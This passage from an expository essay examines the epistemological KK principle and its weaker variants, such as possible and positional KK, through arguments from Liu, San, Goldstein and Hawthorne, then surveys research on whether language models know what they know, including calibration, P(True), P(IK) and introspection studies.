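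That reply would not help with longer chains of Ks. By repeating the argument, Liu shows that possible KK also rules out knowing p while knowing that one does not 100-know p. Goldstein and Hawthorne's Doubting Dudley says that he does not 100-know that he has hands, and whether he threatens possible KK depends on whether he knows this. If he is merely stubborn, he is no threat, because he could have held a different view. But if he knows that he has no belief with a hundred levels, and that 100-knowing would require one, then he knows that he does not 100-know that he has hands, and he is surely confident enough to know that he has them. A defender of possible KK would have to say that Dudley does have the hundred levels of belief, in the sense that he is disposed to agree at each level, but this is not a natural description of him.

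### Fragile knowledge and inexact perception

Goldstein also describes a counterexample to Fragility that does not involve confidence, drawn from one of Williamson's models of inexact knowledge. A room appears to someone to be 75 degrees Fahrenheit. Her margin for error is 5 degrees if the appearance is exactly right, and grows by one degree for every degree by which it is wrong. The temperature is in fact 77, so her margin is 7, and she knows only that the temperature is between 68 and 82.

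She knows that the temperature is between 68 and 82, but she does not know that she knows this, and would not have known it even if the appearance had been exactly right. In that case she would have known that the temperature was between 70 and 80, but for all she knew it could have been 80. At 80 she could have ruled out only temperatures below 65 or above 85, so she would not have known that it was between 68 and 82. Since she knows how her margin works, she can follow this reasoning, and so she knows that she does not know that she knows the temperature is between 68 and 82. Possible KK therefore fails in this model. The argument is shorter than San's argument about the tree but, like San's, assumes that the observer knows a great deal about her own limits.

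Goldstein saves Fragility by changing the margin. It stays at 5 degrees as long as the appearance is wrong by no more than 5, and widens beyond that. If the temperature appears to be 75 and is actually from 70 to 80, the observer knows that it is between 70 and 80, and knows that she knows this. Occurrent KK still fails when the error is larger. At 82 degrees her margin is 12, so she knows that the temperature is between 63 and 87. But for all she knows the temperature is 87, where her margin would be 17, so she does not know that she knows it is between 63 and 87.

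This proves that one can accept Fragility without accepting occurrent KK, which is what Goldstein set out to show. But in the revised model, when the temperature is exactly 80, the observer knows that it is not even slightly higher. Goldstein calls this cliff-edge knowledge, and anyone who rejected KK because Magoo cannot tell a tree from one an inch taller will find it hard to accept.

### Do all the weaker principles fall with possible KK?

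Liu concludes that defenders of KK cannot fall back on weaker principles, because possible KK captures what these principles have in common. *Iteration and Preservation* accepts the objection to possible KK but disputes this conclusion. It argues, among other things, that the same reasoning defeats similarly weakened versions of principles that hardly anyone wants to give up.

Deduction is an example. The principle that people know everything that follows from what they know is false, so we might weaken it to say that it is always possible for them to know it. Suppose Ruth knows that the number on her raffle ticket is 391 and that she has never worked out whether 391 is prime. Since 391 is 17 times 23, it follows from what she knows that the number on her ticket is not prime and she does not know that it is not prime. She could not know this conjunction, for the reason we saw with the oak.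 Deduction is still a way of gaining knowledge, so the better conclusion is that "it is possible to know" was the wrong way to weaken the principle. We should say instead that if someone knows something and competently deduces a consequence from it, she knows the consequence.

The thesis suggests a parallel principle for second-order knowledge, Moderate KK, on which someone who knows p also knows that she knows it if she competently introspects that knowledge. This does not imply possible KK, because there may be no possible situation in which one both knows p and introspects that knowledge. For example, Ruth may know that she is not introspecting, but if she introspected, this would no longer be true. The thesis compares introspection to a camera that films everything in a room, including its own switch. The camera could never film the switch in the "off" position, but this is not a defect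 in the camera.

Das and Salow's version of positional KK also escapes Liu's argument, because it covers only people who are able to apply the rule KNOW to what they know, and Jean arguably is not. So the argument does not defeat every weaker principle in the literature, but those that survive do so because they are less informative. Moderate KK leaves open how often people can competently introspect what they know, and the thesis expresses reluctance to accept even Moderate KK.

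### When ignorance is knowable too

San's model with the endless chains of worlds shows that possible KK does not imply occurrent KK in ordinary epistemic logic. *Iteration and Preservation* describes a way to derive occurrent KK from possible KK using Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's sentence "everything is as it actually is". Suppose Ruth knows both Tom's address and this sentence. By possible KK, there is a possible situation in which she knows that she knows both. But the sentence is true only in the actual situation, so that situation must be the actual one, and she does know that she knows the address. *Iteration and Preservation* calls such arguments risky, because logicians have not settled how "knows" and "actually" interact.

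San proves a related result without using "actually". His collapse theorem combines possible KK with its negative twin, which says that if one does not know that p, it is possible that one knows that one does not know it (¬Kp → ◇K¬Kp). Together they imply both occurrent KK and the stronger principle that whoever does not know something knows that she doesn't (¬Kp → K¬Kp). Even most defenders of KK reject this stronger principle, and Ruth's neighbour is a counterexample to it. He is sure that Tom lives at number 12, but he does not know that Tom lives there, and does not know that he doesn't know it. The negative twin sounds harmless even in this case, because the neighbour could have known that he didn't know if someone had told him that he had the wrong house.

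A proposition is "open" for Ruth if she does not know that it is false. The main step in the proof is to show that whenever p is true, Ruth knows that she knows that p is open. We can call this the openness claim.

1. Suppose the openness claim is false. Then for some p, this conjunction is true: p, and Ruth does not know that she knows that p is open. Call the conjunction c.
2. Since c is true, Ruth does not know that it is false. So c is open for her.
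3. That c is open is a fact about something Ruth does not know. So, by the negative twin, it is possible that she knows that c is open.
4. Two uses of possible KK add two more levels. There is a possible situation in which Ruth 3-knows that c is open.
5. When a conjunction is open, each half is open. So in this situation Ruth 3-knows that p is open. She also 3-knows that, for all she knows, she does not know that she knows that p is open.
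6. The last part of step 5 amounts to her 3-knowing that she does not 3-know that p is open. Whatever she knows is true, so she does not 3-know it. But step 5 also states that she does.

The openness claim is already very strong. Suppose that p is false. Then "not p" is true, so Ruth knows that "not p" is open, which means she knows that she does not know p. It is therefore not open for her that she knows p. So if it is open for Ruth that she knows p, then p is true. This rules out cases like the neighbour's, where it is open for him that he knows that Tom lives at number 12, but Tom does not live there.

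Occurrent KK now follows. Ruth knows Tom's address. By the openness claim, she knows that she knows that it is open that she knows the address. Whatever it is open for her that she knows is true, and she can rely on this in her reasoning, so she knows that she knows Tom's address.

Deriving the other principle takes one more step. If Ruth does not know p, then by the openness claim she knows that it is open that she does not know p, which means she knows that she does not know that she knows p. By occurrent KK, if she knew p, she would know that she knew it. So she can conclude that she does not know p.

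The theorem assumes that knowledge is factive and that the logic of knowledge is normal, so Ruth, like the idealised agents of epistemic logic, knows every logical consequence of what she knows. San reports that much weaker assumptions are enough. The theorem also requires both principles to hold for every proposition, even one as contorted as c, in every possible situation, so it doesn't apply to someone who merely happens to satisfy them on some occasion.

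Anyone who accepts possible KK must therefore reject its negative twin, and vice versa. *Iteration and Preservation* treats this theorem as less relevant than Liu's argument, because it is unclear why anyone would accept the negative twin. San replies in effect that some of the main arguments for possible KK seem to support the negative twin as well. A direct counterexample to the twin is also hard to find. A brain in a vat with deceptive senses does not know that it is in a vat, but San points out that it could have known this by some other means, such as divine revelation.

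### A test that always gives an answer

San applies the collapse theorem to introspection. Suppose that everything Ruth knows goes into a mental store. When she wonders whether she knows something, she searches the store, and the search always ends with the verdict "known" or "not known". Suppose also that the verdict is always right, and that it is always possible for her to come to know its content. Then whenever she knows something, it is possible for her to know that she does, and whenever she does not, it is possible for her to know that she does not. If this holds as a law, the theorem applies, and Ruth already knows, of every proposition, whether she knows it.

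Nobody fits this description, so some part of it must be false. If the search always ends in a verdict, and the verdicts can always become knowledge, then the search must sometimes return "known" for something she does not know, or "not known" for something she does. A better memory or sharper introspection would not remove the problem, because it does not come from any human weakness.

This result does not imply that the errors are frequent, or that they concern anything Ruth would ever ask about. She could go through a list of her twenty closest friends, correctly sort their addresses into those she knows and those she does not, and come to know that she had sorted each one correctly. The theorem does not rule this out, because it needs the two principles to hold for all propositions, and a finite list omits nearly all of them.

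The theorem also does not rule out a test that sometimes returns no verdict. A search might return "known" for everything Ruth knows and run forever on everything else. If she could always come to know its verdicts, the search would make possible KK true of her without making its negative twin true, so there would be no collapse. Liu's argument still applies to such a search, because the argument requires only possible KK. If Ruth could ever be in Jean's position, the search would also have to return no verdict on some things she knows, or return some verdicts that she could not come to know.

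A correct verdict can be impossible to know because looking for it changes the facts. If Ruth knows that she is not searching her memory, she stops knowing it as soon as she starts to search. She could still learn afterwards that she had known it. Likewise, Jean could learn from her teacher tomorrow that today she knew the date without knowing that she knew it. The proofs concern only what someone knows at a given time about her own knowledge at that time.

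### Positional KK

These results apply to positional KK only if being in a position to know something implies that it is possible to know it. Given that implication, whatever refutes possible KK also refutes positional KK. Spencer, for one, denies the implication. If he is right, Jean may be in a position to know that she knows something even though it is impossible for her to know that she knows it.

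Das and Salow have their own reason to deny the implication, since they model positional KK on deduction. *Iteration and Preservation* reports that Salow has resisted it because of cases like the raffle ticket. Ruth knows that the number is 391, and she knows that she does not know that it is not prime. If people are in a position to know whatever they can easily deduce from what they know, she is in a position to know the conjunction that the number is not prime and she does not know that it is not prime. But she cannot know this conjunction. One could instead conclude from the example that deduction does not always put people in a position to know its conclusions, but then the comparison with deduction would give positional KK less support.

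Positional iteration is safer because, even if being in a position to know something implies that one could know it, the principle implies only that someone who knows p could know that it is possible for her to know p (Kp → ◇K◇Kp). Jean could know this about the date of Elizabeth's death, since she only has to suppose that she might have looked it up.

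## What can the full KK principle explain that the weaker ones cannot?

Defenders of KK often point to things it would explain, such as why certain remarks sound absurd and how people manage to act together. Goldstein and Hawthorne object that the weaker principles do not explain these things, and that anyone convinced by such arguments should therefore accept occurrent KK instead.

### A remark that sounds wrong

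Suppose Ruth looks out of the window and says, "It is raining, but I don't know whether I know that it is." Philosophers call such remarks dubious assertions, and David Sosa drew attention to them in 2009. San imagines a conversation in which Ruth says that it is raining and a friend tells someone else that she knows it is. Ruth protests that she never said that, and that she doesn't know whether she knows it. The friend can only ask her again whether it is raining.

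The usual explanation starts with a simpler remark, "It is raining, but I don't know that it is". Williamson holds that one should assert only what one knows. To know that the remark is true, Ruth would have to know both that it is raining and that she does not know that it is, which is impossible. So she cannot make the remark without breaking Williamson's rule.

Occurrent KK extends this explanation to the dubious assertion:

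1. Suppose Ruth knows that it is raining and she does not know that she knows it.
2. Then she knows each half, so she knows that it is raining.
3. By occurrent KK, she knows that she knows that it is raining.
4. But she also knows the second half, so it is true, and she does not know that she knows that it is raining. This is a contradiction.

With positional KK, we can conclude at step 3 only that Ruth is in a position to know that she knows it is raining. This is consistent with step 4, since she may not have formed the belief that she knows it. Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about positional iteration, which implies only that she is in a position to know that she is in a position to know that it is raining. So neither principle, applied in this way, rules out that she knows what she says.

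The argument doesn't establish occurrent KK either. San observes that if nobody can know a dubious assertion, it follows only that someone who knows p can never rule out that she knows that she knows it. This principle, which Goldstein calls Fragility, is possible KK with "possible" read as "for all one knows". So possible KK explains the remark as well as occurrent KK does.

The full KK principle does so by ruling out people who seem possible, like Jean, who knows the date of Elizabeth's death and could learn that she does not know that she knows it. Fawell's *Interrogating the Linguistic Argument for KK* adds a man who so badly wants to be famous for professing to know nothing that he can no longer believe he knows anything. He still knows where his house is and fills in forms correctly. Like Jean, he can notice that he doesn't believe he knows where his house is, and infer that he does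 not know that he knows it.

This style of explanation may also prove too much. San points out that it sounds just as bad to decline to say whether it is raining and then add that, for all one knows, one knows that it is. Explaining this in the same way would require the negative counterpart of possible KK, and by San's collapse theorem, anyone who accepts both principles must also accept that people always know when they do not know something. Either the two remarks sound bad for different reasons, or the explanation of the first is flawed.

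### Can positional KK explain the remark after all?

The argument with positional KK failed because we applied the principle only to the first half of Ruth's remark. If she knows the whole remark, then by positional KK she is in a position to know that she knows it. Suppose one can be in a position to know only what one can know. Then it is possible for her to know that she knows the whole remark, which leads to the same contradiction as in Jean's case. So she cannot know the remark after all.

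Fawell discusses a similar argument and doubts its assumptions. Anita has excellent evidence for a claim she does not believe, and she could easily tell that she does not believe it. Fawell finds it plausible that she is in a position to know that the claim is true and in a position to know that she does not know it, although she cannot know both. The argument also assumes that someone who knows that she knows a conjunction knows that she knows each half, and a person with misleading evidence about how knowledge works might be an exception.

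The assumption about possibility matters more. If being in a position to know something implies that one could know it, positional KK explains Ruth's remark, but it also implies possible KK and has the same problem with Jean. If being in a position to know doesn't imply this, Jean is no longer a problem, but positional KK doesn't explain Ruth's remark.

Fawell also considers a way of avoiding this assumption. Ruth can properly say that she doesn't know whether she knows something only if she has considered the question. If people come to know whatever they are in a position to know as soon as they consider it, Ruth already knows that she knows it is raining, so the second half of her remark is false. But people can consider something they are in a position to know without coming to know it. Nell, who distrusts her memory, can consider whether she knows Tom's address without ever believing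 that she does. Others form the belief on a bad basis, such as a pattern in a friend's tea leaves.

Such people are unusual, and Ruth's remark sounds wrong to us even though we know nothing about her. A generalisation about normal speakers may therefore be enough to explain our reaction. But it would explain why we expect the remark to be improper, not why nobody could know it to be true.

### A rule about saying "I don't know"

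Another option is to explain what is wrong with Ruth's statement by how people converse. Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a rule of thumb that one should not say "I don't know whether p" if one is interested in the question and in a position to know p. A listener who expects Ruth to follow the rule will infer that she is not in a position to know that she knows it is raining. By positional KK, it follows that she doesn't know it is raining, although she has just asserted that it is.

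Goldstein and Hawthorne reject the rule because it forbids acceptable remarks. A student in a mathematics exam has to decide whether a complicated claim is true. She could deduce the answer from what she knows, so on some accounts she is in a position to know it. But until she deduces it, she can acceptably say that she doesn't know whether the claim is true.

They also describe someone looking at a red wall in good light who has general sceptical doubts. Some defenders of positional KK would say that he knows the wall is red and is in a position to know that he knows it, and that his doubts only stop him from believing that he knows it. Yet he can reasonably say that he doesn't know whether he knows the wall is red.

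Finally, suppose a visitor to a zoo knows that she is looking at a zebra, and knows that she knows it. She has been reading Robert Nozick and Fred Dretske, who deny that we always know what we can deduce from what we know. So she says, "I don't know whether I know that the animal isn't a cleverly disguised mule." If Nozick and Dretske are wrong, she does know that it isn't, and by positional KK she is in a position to know that she knows. The rule would then forbid a remark that seems entirely reasonable.

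A defender could limit the rule to questions that a moment's thought would settle. That would handle the exam, but not the other two people, who have thought about the question and are still undecided. Their cases also suggest that the rule is aimed at the wrong thing. "I don't know whether I know" can be acceptable by itself, but it sounds wrong when added to an assertion of the thing in question.

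Several philosophers explain this clash without using any version of KK. Goldstein reports that Williamson compares it to ordering someone to stand to attention and adding that one doesn't know whether one has the authority to give the order. Benton, in *Dubious Objections from Iterated Conjunctions*, also avoids relying on KK in defending the rule that one should assert only what one knows. He suggests that a speaker follows the rule but is careless if she asserts something she knows while having no view on whether she knows it.

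Fawell proposes that one should assert something only if one believes that one knows it. Ruth should therefore believe that she knows her whole remark and, if she is rational, that she knows each half. This means believing both that she knows it is raining and that she knows that she does not know that she knows it. This is like believing "The shop is open, but I know that I don't know that it is", which nobody should believe.

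Greco objects that, on explanations like Williamson's and Benton's, someone who knows a date without knowing that she knows it may state the date but has no proper way to defend herself if challenged. Goldstein, whose own account has a similar consequence, replies that speakers may sometimes have no good answer. That seems right about Jean, who would not know what to say if someone asked how she knew when Elizabeth died. If an explanation of this kind works, positional KK's inability to explain Ruth's remark does not count against it, but the remark also gives us no reason to accept KK in any form.

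### Defusing a bomb together

The argument from coordination concerns how people act rather than what they say. In an example of San's, the members of a task force are at separate terminals and must all enter the same code to defuse a bomb. Once one member enters it, the bomb will go off unless the others enter it too within a time limit. Headquarters sends everyone the code over an open channel, and they all enter it.

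Now suppose headquarters sends each member a private message instead. Each assumes that headquarters meant to write to the whole group but wrote only to her by mistake. She therefore thinks nobody else has the code, and doesn't enter it.

Everyone knows the code in both versions, but they have common knowledge of it only with the open channel. This means that everyone knows the code, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge therefore requires each member to know that she knows the code, to know that she knows that, and so on. If occurrent KK is true, she has all these levels of knowledge about herself just by knowing the code, but she still needs the open channel to learn what the others know.

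Goldstein and Hawthorne use the example of two generals on opposite hilltops, whose attack will succeed only if both attack at once. If the generals will attack only when they have common knowledge that they will, each needs infinitely many levels of knowledge. Positional KK and positional iteration do not guarantee that the generals have all these levels. With only these principles, each level would be a further achievement, so common knowledge would be hard to attain.

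One could reply that we only have to explain how common knowledge is possible. San gives such an argument from possible KK. Suppose the task force consists of Ines and Omar, and that whatever either knows or could know about the code, the other also knows or could know.

1. Ines knows the code.
2. Since their situations are alike, Omar knows it too.
3. By possible KK, Ines could know that she knows the code.
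4. Since their situations are alike, Omar could also know that Ines knows it.
5. By possible KK, Omar could know that he knows the code.
6. Since their situations are alike, Ines could also know that Omar knows it.

Similar reasoning leads to higher levels. But steps 4 and 6 leave open whether Ines and Omar could know these things about each other at the same time, and Heylen's example of the uncounted books showed that two things can each be possible without being possible together. A bigger problem is that common knowledge is also possible when headquarters sends private messages, at least if remote possibilities count, because headquarters could have used the open channel. The team defuses the bomb in one version and not in the other because of what its members actually know.

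San adds that this argument, like the argument from assertion, has a negative version. Suppose headquarters sends a code over the open channel and then retracts it. The bomb will go off if only some members enter a code, but if everyone enters the same wrong code, the terminals just shut down briefly. If the retraction also comes over the open channel, everyone waits. If it comes in private messages, each member expects the others to enter the retracted code, so they enter it too. To explain in the same way how it can be common knowledge that nobody knows the code, we would again need the negative version of possible KK.

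A better reply for positional KK is that coordination may not require anyone to have all these levels of knowledge. After the open message, Ines enters the code without thinking about the fortieth level. She can do this because she would find no reason to hesitate if she did think about it. After a private message, she would hesitate as soon as she wondered whether the others had the code. This reply works only if people can coordinate without common knowledge. Goldstein and Hawthorne assume that the generals cannot, but San notes that Harvey Lederman has argued against common knowledge. If Ines only needs to have no reason to hesitate, positional KK explains her part in defusing the bomb about as well as occurrent KK does.

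### Does Jane know that she knows that she knows that she knows?

Goldstein and Hawthorne quote another argument for KK, from Greco. Suppose someone grants that Jane knows that she knows that she knows what time the film starts, but asks whether she also knows that she knows that she knows that she knows it. Greco thinks there is no natural way to interpret this question without heavy-duty philosophical theory. Occurrent KK can explain this, because it implies that anyone who 3-knows something also 4-knows it, so the speaker has already granted what he is asking about. The weaker principles allow Jane to 3-know the time without 4-knowing it, so on those principles the question should make sense.

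The question of whether Jane has a fourth level of knowledge about the film is hard to follow, but that is only part of the trouble. We can make sense of long questions when they involve more than one person. It takes some effort to work out whether Ines knows that Omar knows that Ines knows that Omar knows the code, but we can see why the answer might matter to someone about to enter it. It is much harder to see what would depend on the answer in Jane's case.

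But if occurrent KK explains why the question is strange, it should be just as strange to grant that Jane knows when the film starts and then ask whether she knows that she knows it. That question is clear, and philosophers have argued about it for decades in the case of Radford's examinee. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the objection that when we say someone knows something, we are not usually prepared to add that they know that they know that they know it. If occurrent KK were part of how we ordinarily understand knowledge, we should be willing to add this.

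Positional KK allows for a different explanation, on which the question has an answer but we can't see why anyone would ask it. We can imagine what might keep Jane from the second level, such as a lack of confidence. But once she has reached the third, it is hard to imagine anything that would keep her from the fourth except not having bothered to think about it.

### The choice between safety and explanation

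Fawell describes a dilemma for anyone who accepts KK because it explains dubious assertions. Occurrent KK explains them well but has plausible counterexamples. Positional KK avoids many of these counterexamples but explains the assertions only if we add doubtful claims about being in a position to know. The same choice arises with coordination and with the question about Jane. The weaker principles avoid many objections because they allow people to know something without knowing that they know it, but the original explanations work only if this is impossible.

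Das and Salow offer the strongest reply about Ruth's remark. Their version of positional KK covers only people who can apply the rule KNOW to what they know, but they argue that the people it leaves out would not make such remarks. A toddler without the concept of knowledge cannot say that she doesn't know whether she knows something. The man who can only dial his friend's number cannot say what the number is. The man who loses confidence when he asks himself whether he knows that Germany won the World Cup will no longer flatly assert that Germany won.

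Everyone else who knows that it is raining is in a position to know that she knows it. Das and Salow think it would be incoherent for such a person to say that it is raining but refuse to take a stance on whether she knows it. They compare this with asserting something while refusing to take a stance on one of its obvious consequences. Even if closure has exceptions, it should still explain why rational people don't refuse in that second case. Das and Salow argue that positional KK, with the same exceptions, explains Ruth's remark in the same way.

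This reply requires only that someone who is considering a question and is in a position to know the obvious answer should not refuse to take a stance on it, not that the remark be unknowable. A person who relies on tea leaves is no counterexample, because she is already reasoning badly. The reply is less convincing for someone with good evidence for a false theory of knowledge, who may have good reason to be undecided. But if a philosopher said that it was raining and that she was undecided whether anyone could know such things, we would probably take her to be making a point about knowledge, and her remark would sound less absurd.

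Goldstein and Hawthorne give a similar explanation of why it is odd to say that an animal is a zebra but that one doesn't know whether it is a disguised mule. They appeal to the principle that people know what they competently deduce from what they know, and suggest that we naturally imagine that the speaker has made the obvious deduction. They deny that a parallel principle about people who competently reflect on whether they know something could explain what KK explains, partly because it is unclear what competent reflection is. But Ruth is evidently reflecting on whether she knows that it is raining, so the parallel principle seems to explain her odd remark roughly as well as their principle explains the one about the zebra.

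None of this shows that the generals have endlessly many levels of knowledge. If they need that many, a defender of a weak principle has to explain where the required beliefs come from. Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest looking for rules by which people who have reached some number of levels automatically acquire the rest, but they do not know of a good candidate. The obvious rule is that whoever believes something also believes that she believes it, but they say that this would bring back occurrent KK when combined with the weak principle. That result also requires a link from believing that one believes something to believing that one knows it. But a rule that whoever believes something also believes that she knows it would raise the same problem more directly.

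A more promising rule would apply only to people who have two or three levels of knowledge. Someone who has seen how to get from the second level to the third may be disposed to agree at every later level, just as a child who understands counting is disposed to agree that each number is larger than the one before. This rule would not imply that toddlers have beliefs about knowledge, or that people like Ruth do when they have never thought about whether they know an address. It would also fit what we found about Jane, since it makes the second level an open question but not the fourth.

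The rule would not help with Magoo, whose higher-order beliefs would not be knowledge even if he had them. It would also need an exception for Doubting Dudley, who has thought about the hundredth level and denies that he has reached it. With such exceptions, the rule comes close to what some defenders of occurrent KK already accept. According to Goldstein and Hawthorne, these defenders treat KK as a generalisation that is not literally true but allows simple and powerful models of human behaviour. Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that such models cannot describe anyone who disagrees with KK. This is a limitation, but it would rarely affect a model of a bomb-disposal team, since few such teams include anyone with a view on KK.

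## Does a language model's ability to tell that it knows depend on how it is asked?

Positional KK allows for cases like that of Ruth, who may not know that she knows Tom's address until someone asks her. For some people, the form of the question also matters. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If you ask him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in apartment 23-H. If you ask him for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans and mutters that he knows it, but can't come up with it.

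Jack should be able to answer both questions if he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, and neither if he doesn't. Elga and Rayo conclude that we cannot describe his mind just by listing his beliefs. They instead use an access table, which lists situations, called elicitation conditions, and the information Jack can use immediately in each.

| Elicitation condition | Information available to Jack |
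|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment. | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H. |
| Someone gives him an apartment number and asks for the name. | Nothing relevant |

We could make a similar table for Das and Salow's man, who can use a friend's phone number only for dialling. Such tables can also include second-order information. When someone asks Jack who lives in 23-H, he can't use the information that it is Beatrice Ogden, but he can apparently use the information that he knows who it is. So he can tell that he knows something when he can't say what it is.

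Elga and Rayo count false information as information, so an access table does not by itself show what someone knows. One of their examples is a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. On their view, someone believes something only if their access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with that belief, so access under one condition is not enough.

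A table could have a separate row for every wording of every question, but then it would only list Jack's answers without explaining them. Elga and Rayo want the conditions to be fine enough to account for as much of his behaviour as possible and coarse enough to describe it systematically. They don't claim that the rows correspond to separate parts of a mind, so we can draw up access tables for language models without assuming that the models work as people do.

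### Four ways of asking

To find out whether a model knows that it knows when Elizabeth I died, researchers first have to decide whether it knows the date. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang et al., 2024) describes a test called Idk that samples several answers to each question and counts the question as known if enough of them are correct. Other tests count a question as known if the answer is in Wikipedia, because developers usually train models on Wikipedia. However, a model does not retain everything in its training text.

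In these studies, a model "knows what it knows" if it can sort the questions it answers correctly from the ones it gets wrong. Most philosophers would require more for knowledge than a good rate of correct answers.

The simplest way to test this is to ask the model whether it knows the answer, yes or no. Researchers can also ask for its confidence, as a number from 0 to 100 or as a label. For example, the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Another method lets the model pass instead of answering, usually with a penalty for wrong answers. Finally, researchers can sample an answer from the model and ask it in a new prompt whether that answer is true.

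They evaluate the results in two ways. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that, for instance, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A model that gets 28% of its answers right and always reports 28% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers are correct.

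### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of this research starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In that paper, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and defined two measures.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. The researchers sampled an answer, asked the model whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "True". On trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks, the models could to some extent separate their correct answers from their wrong ones, and larger models did better. The models also did better when the prompt included several other answers they had given to the same question. Adding worked examples of the task to the prompt mainly improved calibration, not the models' ability to separate correct answers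 from wrong ones.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated without reference to any particular answer. The researchers added a component to the model and trained it to predict this probability. After training only on trivia questions, the component also partly predicted which mathematics and programming questions the model would answer correctly, though its predictions on those questions were poorly calibrated.

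Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) is about the world, whereas P(IK) is about the model. Using P(True) to decide whether the model knows something is therefore like following Byrne's rule KNOW, and it has the same weakness we saw when Ruth's neighbour applied that rule to a false belief. The models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, so a wrong answer could easily get a high P(True).

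Kadavath and colleagues mention in a footnote a different doubt about P(IK), that the trained component may have learned how hard a question is in general, not whether this model can answer it. To check, they compared two similarly capable models trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The difference was small, but it is some evidence that P(IK) depends on more than general difficulty.

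P(IK) also rose when the researchers added a relevant document to a trivia question or a helpful hint to a mathematical problem. This is the right response, because the added material makes the question easier to answer. A new prompt can therefore change what a model knows as well as how well it can tell that it knows it, so a fair comparison between two ways of asking has to keep the first-order knowledge the same.

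Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models trained only to predict text. The models people use today are also trained to follow instructions, and many companies do not reveal their models' probabilities, so researchers often have to ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. These statements can be unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models with three to nine billion parameters express nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. These are small models, and the figure may not hold for the largest ones.

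### Reports about the model or about the question?

Since 2022, researchers have also asked whether a model has privileged access to its own states, that is, whether its reports about itself draw on anything that an outsider couldn't use just as well.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues describe someone taking a sleeping person's temperature. When the sleeper wakes up and reads the thermometer, she can say whether she has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads it. They propose that an AI system introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

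One study tested whether four models from OpenAI and Google could judge their own "sampling temperature", the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from a sentence that model had written. The models seem to have based their answers on what kind of sentence one would expect at a high temperature.

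Grammar provides a more precise test, because researchers can directly measure which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) used 1,048 pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk". For each pair, they calculated the difference between the log probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences. They then prompted the model in eight ways, sometimes asking which sentence was grammatical and sometimes asking which one it was more likely to produce.

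The researchers tested 21 models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. All scored above chance both when the researchers compared probabilities and when the models answered questions, but the two methods often gave different results for the same pair. Their agreement was only about 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 294 pairs that divided the models most, the correlation between a model's measured preferences and its prompted answers never exceeded 0.25. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better on the probability comparison, while larger models did better on the questions.

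The researchers tested for privileged access by checking whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as one trained on the same text in a different order. They found no such advantage. In a second experiment, they asked models which of two words was more likely to come next and got the same result, even with meaningless strings of words for which no answer was correct.

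This is good evidence that these models did not answer by consulting their own probabilities, but it doesn't show that they failed to know what they knew. Most of the prompts were about English rather than the model, and a model can answer such questions from what it has read about grammar. Its two kinds of grammatical knowledge may belong in different rows of an access table, like Jack's knowledge of his neighbour. The researchers also acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

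*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments that seemed to have found introspection. In one, a prompt contradicted something a model had learned in training, for instance by presenting evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The experimenters used the model's activations to calculate how strongly it favoured the true answer and how strongly it favoured the false one, then divided each set of results into three groups. After seeing 30 examples, the model had to predict which group a result belonged to.

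Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that received only the model's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". These representations contain no information about the rest of the prompt or the model's later processing.

| Model and task | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, strength of the true answer | 46% | 50% |
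| Llama 3 70B, strength of the false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the false answer | 42% | 50% |

The models could therefore have done as well without any access to their own states. Singh and colleagues suspect that simple properties of the names, such as how often they occur in text, were enough. Whether the models used such cues is unproven, but their success is not evidence that they used anything more.

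The other experiment can't have this flaw, because the experimenters altered the model's activations directly. They added a pattern that represents some concept, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Singh and colleagues included trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models could also answer that the prompt was responsible, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. The models may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

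Singh and colleagues think that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and a report that comes from a state representing the model's other states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. The report would be accurate and rely on internal information, but the program would not represent its activations as its own states. They conclude that the evidence so far does not establish this kind of introspection, without concluding that models are incapable of it.

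### Does second-order knowledge require privileged access?

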